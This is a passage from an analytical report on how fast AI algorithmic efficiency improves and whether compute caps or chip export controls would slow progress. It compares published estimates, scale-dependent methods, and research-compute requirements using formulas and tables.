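The estimate is sensitive to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. Using k from Llama 2 (0.20) gives 4-fold a year. Using k from Llama 3.1 (0.12), with the slightly different trend in b that results, gives 20-fold. Across all three generations, the intervals run from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no good reason to drop it. Whether the central estimate is 4-fold, 6-fold or 20-fold therefore depends largely on twelve models from one company.

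The same fit gives a rough estimate of how much progress would slow if training compute stopped growing. Frontier capability has risen by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would raise it by about 0.3. At that pace, what now takes a year would take 1.8 years, close to the 1.9 years from the simple freeze formula with sixfold efficiency growth. The 0.3 estimate has a wide range (0.1 to 0.5), and the calculation, like the formula, assumes that methods keep improving at the same pace.

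### How much of the frontier is compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, approached the question from the other side. They asked why some models score higher than others, and how much of the answer is simply that the developer used more compute. Their sample has 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. For each one they took a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated training compute with the 6ND rule. Then they fitted

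ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder,

where y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which turns the usual S-shaped curve into a straight line. The period term stands for methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer term for whatever a company does better than others, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder covers everything peculiar to one model.

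Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. With the same compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) score 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). The shared progress between the two periods is therefore equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). The periods' midpoints are a little over a year and a half apart, so this is about 3.5-fold a year, not far from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues.

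But the estimate is less stable than it looks. The entire gain had appeared by the middle period, with no further gain afterwards. When Mertens and colleagues included only the 122 models from ten major developers, the estimated gain was about 2.2-fold, too small to distinguish statistically from no gain.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance, and 47% is specific to individual models. Even excluding the most extreme tenth at each end, two models from the same company can differ in efficiency by a factor of 41. Supporters of compute controls will want to quote a different figure, that 80 to 90% of frontier performance comes from compute, but it describes only the best model in the first period and the best in the last. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B to compute, and 88% of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between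 the two, compute grew about 5,000-fold and the score improved by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the remainder subtracted 1.3.

Llama 2 70B was never a frontier model, however. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, during the same first period, and Llama 2 70B, with its corrected score of 30%, would hardly have ranked first in a sample that included GPT-4. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Ho and colleagues (2024) put the training budgets of frontier models around GPT-4's time at 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times as much.

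The compute figure for GPT-4.5, at the other end of the comparison, is also doubtful. It is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and Mertens and colleagues warn that such estimates are very uncertain. That is eight times the compute of the largest run for which Epoch AI had any figure in mid-2026. The large negative remainder is another reason for doubt. It could mean that GPT-4.5 was an unusually inefficient model for OpenAI, but an overestimate of its compute would produce the same result in the regression.

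Keeping the 7.5-fold shared progress and changing only the compute figures gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

| Comparison | Growth in compute | Compute's share of the combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, as published | 5,000-fold | 81% |
| GPT-4 (10²⁵ FLOP) to GPT-4.5, as published | 400-fold | 75% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, if GPT-4.5 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 50-fold | 66% |

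The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale and cover only compute and shared methods. Choosing Llama 2 70B inflates compute's share, but the doubtful figure for GPT-4.5 inflates it about as much. With both changed, compute accounts for about two thirds, close to what Ho and colleagues found for the previous decade.

Mertens and colleagues ran a check that leaves out all the LifeArchitect.ai estimates for proprietary models. The best late model is then DeepSeek-V3, to which they assign 10^25.8 FLOP, and compute again contributes more than anything else. But that compute figure makes the check less convincing, because it matches the 6ND rule only if one counts all 671 billion of the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that activates 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives about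 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute would then explain about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds between the two models' scores, and methods and data would have to explain the rest.

The claim that compute drives the frontier has decent support, but "80 to 90%" is too precise and probably too high. On a mathematics test, Mertens and colleagues found that compute's share was about 75% at both dates and that shared methods produced an 11-fold gain.

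### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. How fast existing capabilities spread depends on it. Catch-up progress is usually faster than progress at the frontier, and most of the very high estimates of efficiency gains refer to it.

Mertens and colleagues also measured efficiency gains by finding the smallest training run that reached a corrected score of 15% on MMLU-Pro. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold. The whole sample covers two and a half years, so these reductions amount to at least 5-fold and 36-fold a year, respectively. The 36-fold figure is fairly close to the top of the range in *The Closing Window*,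 which is 60-fold a year.

Some of the difference comes from how the models are chosen. A catch-up estimate follows the most efficient model at each date, which can be far ahead of a typical model, given the 41-fold spread in efficiency within companies. Ho and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect of this kind when they followed the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable, which raised their central estimate from 6-fold to 9-fold a year.

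Distillation matters even more. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller model to imitate the larger one. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only about 100 billion tokens of training for a model of this size and leaves out all the compute used to train the parent. Only a developer that has a good parent model, or can download one, can reach the score with so little compute, so the 50-fold figure is a poor guide to what a country cut off from both chips and foreign models could do. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their sixfold estimate.

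Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on whether they use loss or test scores. The 2024 study used loss, which measures how well models predict ordinary text, after their main training, so it leaves out gains from later fine-tuning and better prompting. Test scores include those gains, but they also rise when a developer chooses training data that resemble the test, and a small model tuned for multiple-choice questions may be much less useful at anything else.

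All of these estimates count gains from better data as gains from better methods, and the 2024 study cannot separate the two. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the gain from data selection at up to threefold but describes that figure as highly uncertain. The source of the data matters for a hardware limit. Filtering out bad web pages takes little compute, and anyone can copy the result. But having a large model write millions of worked solutions uses compute that no estimate of the final training run includes.

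### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which produce a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, are the clearest case of compute use becoming less visible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes particularly large gains from this approach on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. In the data of Ho and colleagues (2025), every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

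Measured by training compute alone, reasoning looks like a huge jump in efficiency. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 and its reasoning model o1, released later the same year, scores 2.28. Using their average value of k, which measures how much capability rises with training compute, a developer would need about 20 times the compute to match that improvement through scale alone. Using the k of individual Llama generations, the figure ranges from 13 to 70 times. Reasoning may not account for the whole difference between the two models, so a cautious estimate of the gain is around tenfold. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5, at 2.16 against 2.09.

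The developer needs extra compute for this gain each time someone uses the model. Each token that DeepSeek-V4-Pro produces takes about 10¹¹ FLOP (2 for each active parameter), while its training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴. If reasoning adds 10,000 tokens to an answer, that adds about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the extra compute for ten billion such answers is about as much as the training run used.

If reasoning replaces a training run ten times as large, the developer saves the equivalent of nine of the smaller runs, but the extra compute for reasoning uses up that saving after about 90 billion answers, or 90 for each of a billion users. This estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, and the extra compute the larger model would have needed for each answer. A laboratory that asks its model a few million hard questions gets the gain for little extra compute, while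 a company with a billion users could soon need more chips than it saved. A shortage of chips, unlike a cap on training operations, would limit this extra compute, and it would affect developers with many users most.

Conversely, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute for running a model about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more for training. Developers can therefore partly choose how to split their chips between training and use, and anyone who measures only one will mistake a shift between the two for progress or decline.

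Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute the models used when run. When they included these models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

### The estimates side by side

To model AI progress on fixed hardware, Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, pooled four estimates of efficiency growth into a single rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Half the weight went to a study of inference, which used the prices of open models to estimate how fast the compute needed to answer science questions at a fixed level of accuracy has fallen. Its estimate was 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The lowest of the four estimates, about 1.1-fold, is drawn from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and counts only gains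 that are the same at every scale. Uncertainty about the pooled rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's main result, more than all the other inputs together.

For a developer that trains its own model from scratch, an efficiency gain of roughly 3-fold a year fits the most evidence, and 6-fold is quite possible. The higher catch-up figures are more relevant to a developer that can copy or distil someone else's model. But every estimate comes from years when the field's compute was growing very fast, so none shows that efficiency would improve as quickly without that growth.

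The last column below applies the delay formula, ln 10 / ln a, to each central estimate. The yearly rates for Mertens and colleagues were converted from their totals.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor (range) | Time to make up a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Cheapest retrained model with AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 4.4 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Fitted trend for image classifiers | 2.5 (1.4–8) | 2.5 years |
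| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Fitted trend in language-model loss, 2012–2023; includes better data, excludes post-training | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 2.3 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Methods common to the field, from test scores of 809 models without reasoning | 3.5 | 1.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | Combined test scores; includes post-training, excludes distilled models | 6 (1–50) | 1.3 years |
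| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | The same scores, following the best methods of each date | 9 (3–40) | 1.0 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, fixed score, major developers | Smallest run reaching 15% on MMLU-Pro; includes distillation but not the parent's compute | 5 or more | 1.5 years or less |
| Mertens and colleagues, fixed score, all developers | The same, with small developers | 36 or more | 0.6 years or less |
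| Inference study cited by Tadepalli | Compute to run, not train, an open model at a fixed score | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 2.0 years, for running costs only |

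## Whether efficiency gains depend on the scale of computing

Some methods may work better the more compute a developer has. If so, part of the measured efficiency gain of about threefold a year came from growth in compute, and a developer whose supply stops growing won't get all of it. The case against hardware limits assumes that a developer with little hardware can still get most of the gain.

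### Gains that grow with compute

As before, f(C) is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance at compute C. A gain is scale-invariant if f is the same at every C and scale-dependent otherwise.

Suppose the efficiency gain f(C) grows as C^0.2 and equals 4 when C is 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundredfold increase in C multiplies the gain by 100^0.2, or about 2.5, so the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP is 10. With the new method, a developer that spends 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP does as well as it would have done with 10²⁴ before, and one that spends 10²⁵ does as well as it would have done with 10²⁶. If the smaller developer's compute budget is frozen, it keeps its fourfold gain but misses the further 2.5-fold increase.

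The same method also widens the gap between these two developers. One has 40 times as much compute as the other but 100 times as much effective compute. If the gain were the same at every scale, the gap would have stayed at 40 times.

### Small gains in small models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, mostly at MIT, test how much past progress depended on scale. They start from the estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods raised efficiency 22,000-fold in about a decade, and look for the inventions responsible.

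Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a tiny model with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they swapped one component for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its inputs, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, reduced it by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67.

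Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older type of network, predicts that the new design should be 21.7 times as efficient as the old one. But when Gundlach and colleagues trained both complete designs, the new one was only 7.9 times as efficient. For four changes that researchers made to the newer type of network after 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing parts one at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine runs worse there than it did in a Model T, so this kind of test exaggerates the importance of each part. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, since using individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a gain of 2.7 times for the four changes and 5.9 times for the full change from the old design to the new one.

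The experiments did not test three other sources of efficiency gains. Published estimates put these gains at twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, at most threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including them raises the total gain from 7.9-fold to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

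Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the switch from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) to Transformers. Before 2017, leading language models were often LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and store information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones, a step called attention, and during training it processes all the tokens in a passage at once.

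They trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers, and fitted a curve to the best results at each compute budget:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Here L is the loss, and 1.9 is the part that no amount of compute can remove. The Transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77 times.

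Setting the two losses equal shows that f(C) grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so a hundredfold increase in C raises the gain about 3.6-fold. The exponents also show that hardware is more valuable with the better method. Losing nine tenths of the compute raises the removable part of the loss by 24% with Transformers, compared with 17% with LSTMs.

Reversing the changes made to the Transformer after 2017 lowered the scaling exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gains from these changes as scale-invariant. That is reasonable over the range they tested, but if the small difference is real, the efficiency gain would nearly double over a millionfold increase in compute.

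### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws, which called for using most of a larger compute budget to train a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 recipe, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it, increases both about 3.2-fold. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments and to details of how they counted parameters and started their training runs.

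Gundlach and colleagues trained no models for this part. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older recipe. Switching gives a gain of a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Putting 10²⁴ FLOP into their formula gives a factor of about 18.

This gain grows with scale because following the older recipe becomes a bigger mistake. A developer limited to 10²⁰ FLOP therefore gains little by switching to the right one. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation can't show how many developers actually followed the older recipe.

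For 2023 they assume a training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which follows the trend for notable models and is well below that year's largest runs. At that scale they attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 to the corrected recipe and 2.6 to all scale-invariant changes combined. These factors multiply to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012, which leaves a factor of 6.5 in the 22,000 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360, and the Transformer alone for 72%.

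### One series of models, two rates of progress

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen for comparison, and two different rates can both be correct. For example, a developer might train a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time but no change in method. Its efficiency gain over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute. Compared with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' example stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero.

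A developer short of chips already has Transformers, so it can make up the shortage only with methods that outperform today's Transformers at its own compute budget. A historical rate of efficiency gains measured from an LSTM baseline overstates what this developer can still gain, because it includes gains the developer already has and others that require more compute. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate a sixfold yearly gain, but they had too few models across a wide range of compute to test whether gains depend on scale, so their estimate doesn't show how much to subtract for these gains.

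*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding that past progress favoured large scales, and gives an extreme alternative to the formula E = A × C:

E = min(A, C) × C.

In this version, better methods help only while A is smaller than C. If compute stops growing, capability cannot rise above C². But a developer whose methods are still well behind its hardware can keep improving after such a freeze until A reaches C.

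### Methods that work at any scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models could keep improving if compute stayed at its present level. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scales, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at larger scales but has little effect or even does harm at small ones.

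They classified seven innovations and estimated the gain from each using published results. For the Transformer, they compared the compute used by different translation systems. The basic Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match or beat a rival that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, and a larger Transformer used about a fiftieth of the compute of another rival. Their estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain is a useful check on Gundlach and colleagues' results because it comes from real systems trained at a much larger scale than the LSTM experiments.

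Then they trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, using nanoGPT, an open-source program. They measured the gain from each change by comparing how many steps the modified and unmodified models needed to reach the unmodified model's final loss. A figure below 1 means that the change did harm.

| Innovation | Classification | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
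|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode token positions) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
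| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data within the chip) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | Independent | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-independent methods together gave a gain of almost 3.5 in the smaller model. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits may slow progress but can't stop it. They also conclude that the limits would hold back work at the frontier, because the largest gains are compute-dependent.

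The experiments support the first part of this conclusion better than they support the classification. The combined gain from the three methods at the bottom of the table fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, which shouldn't happen if they are independent of scale. The two dependent methods went from harmful to roughly neutral and never showed a clear benefit. The gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong. Sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.418 against 3.542), which should mean a gain above 1 under Sanderson and colleagues' definition. The top of the range for mixture of experts, 11, is the ratio of chip hours between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, two models that differ in many other ways.

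Counting operations can understate how much a developer with few chips gains from a more efficient method. FlashAttention, for example, leaves the number of operations the same, so its formal gain is a factor of 1, or no improvement, but it cut the training time of the larger model from 484 minutes to 320.

### How far the small experiments reach

Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 3,360 depends on extending curves from about 10¹⁷ FLOP to more than 10²². Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of their results, finds the scale-dependence argument plausible but objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the exponents can change the result a lot over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed,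 the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every case.

The LSTM curve's shallower slope could also be partly a result of poor tuning. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, and the best settings change with model size. Researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers, and few tried to do the same for LSTMs. Poor tuning may also have made the gains from new optimisers seem to shrink with scale. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, report that the advantage of the fastest new optimisers over the standard one falls from 1.4-fold in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across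 Scales* (2025) found that the advantage persists in larger models if researchers adjust the settings properly for each size.

Mixture-of-experts models, which Gundlach and colleagues counted as a fixed twofold gain, provide better evidence for scale dependence. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. They tuned mixture-of-experts and dense models separately and found that the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute. For a design that uses about 3% of its experts for each token, their fitted coefficients imply that every tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about a quarter.

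They predicted a more than sevenfold efficiency gain at 10²² FLOP and then tested the prediction. A model with 0.85 billion active parameters slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters after both were trained on the same trillion tokens. Most of their experiments used between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so this result required much less extrapolation than the LSTM result.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments on training data, which neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Sanderson and colleagues did. They used compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They chose a public training recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Over the whole period, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold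 gain. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

Gains from better data may favour developers with less compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites a study in which filtering became counterproductive once there was enough compute. Data may also explain recent progress that scale can't, since Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little.

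Nobody has published a measurement of f(C), the efficiency gain as a function of compute, for reinforcement learning. A model has to succeed at a task at least occasionally before reinforcement learning can improve it, and small models seem to level off sooner than large ones. Forethought thinks the gain probably grows with scale but calls the evidence inconclusive.

### Progress on a fixed budget

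Several estimates try to remove the effect of growing compute. Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, in which methods became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 when compute grows as it did historically. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is only 155-fold, and nearly all of it comes from the Transformer.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, gets a low figure by a different method. Statistical studies of published models estimate the yearly rate of progress as a ratio whose denominator is the return to extra training data. They estimate that return to be far lower than experiments with fixed methods suggest, which makes progress look too fast. Whitfill's first-pass correction divides the yearly growth rate by nine, which reduces the 2.7-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024)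 to about 1.12-fold a year. This correction is much larger than dividing the cumulative 22,000-fold gain by ten.

The last column uses the delay formula, ln 10 / ln a.

| Estimate | What it includes | Yearly factor | Time to make up a tenfold shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Methods from 2017 to 2025 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, including the Transformer | 1.9 | 3.6 years |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data from 2019 to 2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 5.1 years |
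| Gundlach and colleagues | Scale-invariant methods only, 2017 to 2023 | 1.17 | 14 years |
| Whitfill's correction | Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate, with growth divided by nine | 1.12 | 21 years |

At threefold a year, the same shortfall would last 2.1 years. Patel and Han's figure is the most useful of the four because it comes from direct experiments and includes gains from better data. It's probably too low for a large developer, because the experiments were too small to show gains that appear only at scale and left out reinforcement learning and other later training. The bottom two rows are hard to reconcile with the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured, unless better data accounted for most of the gains.

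### Large laboratories and very tight caps

A large laboratory under export controls can still use the scale-dependent methods that researchers have measured. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 750 times the budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves and nearly a thousand times the scale at which Tian and colleagues predicted a sevenfold gain from mixture of experts. If such a laboratory lost nine tenths of its chips, it would still have enough compute for Transformers and mixture-of-experts models to improve efficiency.

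The controls do make each new scale-dependent method less useful to that laboratory than to its rivals, even if the method is published. At the rate Tian and colleagues found for mixture of experts, a tenfold gap in compute becomes roughly a 13-fold gap in effective compute, measured against dense models. If f(C) grows as C^0.2, the tenfold gap becomes 18-fold.

A cap on training compute would have to be extremely low to eliminate the known efficiency gains. Forethought discusses a proposed international limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, and at that scale both mixture of experts and Chinchilla scaling still bring large gains. A developer limited to about 10¹⁸ FLOP would lose most of these gains and have to rely on better data and modest improvements like those in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

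A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would instead stop these gains from growing and prevent developers from using any method that helps only in larger runs. Forethought therefore expects such a cap to hold back capability for longer than a threefold yearly fall in compute requirements would imply. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, a developer limited to a hundredth of the compute it wanted would need about ten years to make up the difference, compared with about four at threefold.

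## Whether finding better algorithms itself needs hardware

The delay formula assumes that the yearly growth in efficiency doesn't depend on how much hardware a developer has. But AI developers find better methods mostly by training models to see what works, and the compute for these experiments, called research compute, comes from the same chips as the final training run. If the experiments need a lot of compute, a hardware limit also slows efficiency growth, and the delays calculated so far are too short. A developer could lose most of its chips and still keep finding better methods if the experiments need little.

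### What 36 innovations took to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind two well-documented open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the main phase of training, that these models or their predecessors used. They range from the Transformer to ways of splitting one model across thousands of chips. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. Where the paper gave enough detail, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

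The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The entry that used the most compute, a method that trains models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP. Nine of the 36 entries used almost no operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers tested one method of splitting up a model on chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s. A cap on hardware would stop that kind of work, but a cap on operations would not affect it.

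Without those nine, the operations used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.14-fold. Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more on each innovation. Frontier training compute grew faster still, at about fivefold a year, so the experiments shrank relative to the largest models.

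Barnett counted how many of the innovations could have been developed under various compute caps. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already.

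But the half of the innovations that fit under the compute cap are mostly older ones. By the figures in Barnett's table, a cap of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to what it took to train GPT-2, would have allowed 21 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 and none of the eight from 2024. Seven of those eight took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. The hardware result also leaves out 2024, since Barnett found chip figures for only 23 innovations, none from that year. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could repeat the Transformer experiments in about three and a half hours, but they would need about a year and a half for the experiments behind multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design that DeepSeek published in 2024.

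Barnett projects that if the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, again excluding those that use almost none, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. He accepts that caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, though they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. At 2.53-fold growth a year, a cap ten times looser would start to affect the typical innovation about two and a half years later.

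### What the catalogue leaves out

Papers mostly report the experiments that worked, so the catalogue misses the failures. Other researchers often checked later, at greater expense, whether a method still helped in a large model, and the catalogue misses much of that work too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish most of their methods. Barnett also left out everything after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

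The missing compute is probably large. The catalogue's most compute-intensive innovation would take 10,000 H100s a little over a day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute outside its final training runs. Even if some of that went to synthetic data, a laboratory that spends billions of dollars a year on experiments must be running a great many of the size the catalogue records, or much larger ones.

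The catalogue may also overstate how much compute researchers need, because the researchers behind these papers had little reason to economise. Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different kinds of methods, but his data can't show this because they come from years when leading laboratories had plenty of compute.

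### How far researchers can replace chips

A laboratory short of chips can try to get more out of its people, who might choose experiments more carefully or design small ones that reveal more. Economists describe how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. It appears in a standard formula known as CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

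R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research output, K is research compute, L is researchers' work, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a loss of one with enough of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, so the scarce input caps output. When it is zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

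If a laboratory loses 90% of its research compute but keeps all its researchers, its research output falls to 24% of its old level, assuming the two inputs have equal weight and σ is 0.7. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −0.43, so the compute term is 0.1^(−0.43), or 2.68. The labour term stays at 1, so the average of the two terms is 1.84, and raising that to the power −2.33 gives 0.24.

| Elasticity σ | Research output left | Researchers needed to restore it |
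|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.7 | 24% | No number is enough; the ceiling is 50% |
| 0 | 10% | Extra researchers add nothing |

If efficiency growth slows in proportion to research output, a threefold yearly gain falls to 1.66-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, 1.30-fold at 0.7 and 1.12-fold at zero. Making up a tenfold shortfall in training compute then takes 4.6, 8.7 and 21 years respectively, instead of 2.1. These rough figures assume a laboratory that has to discover everything itself. A laboratory that can read other people's papers would catch up sooner.

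### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the way AI companies divided their spending. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by shifting heavily towards chips, and the size of the shift gives σ:

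ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,
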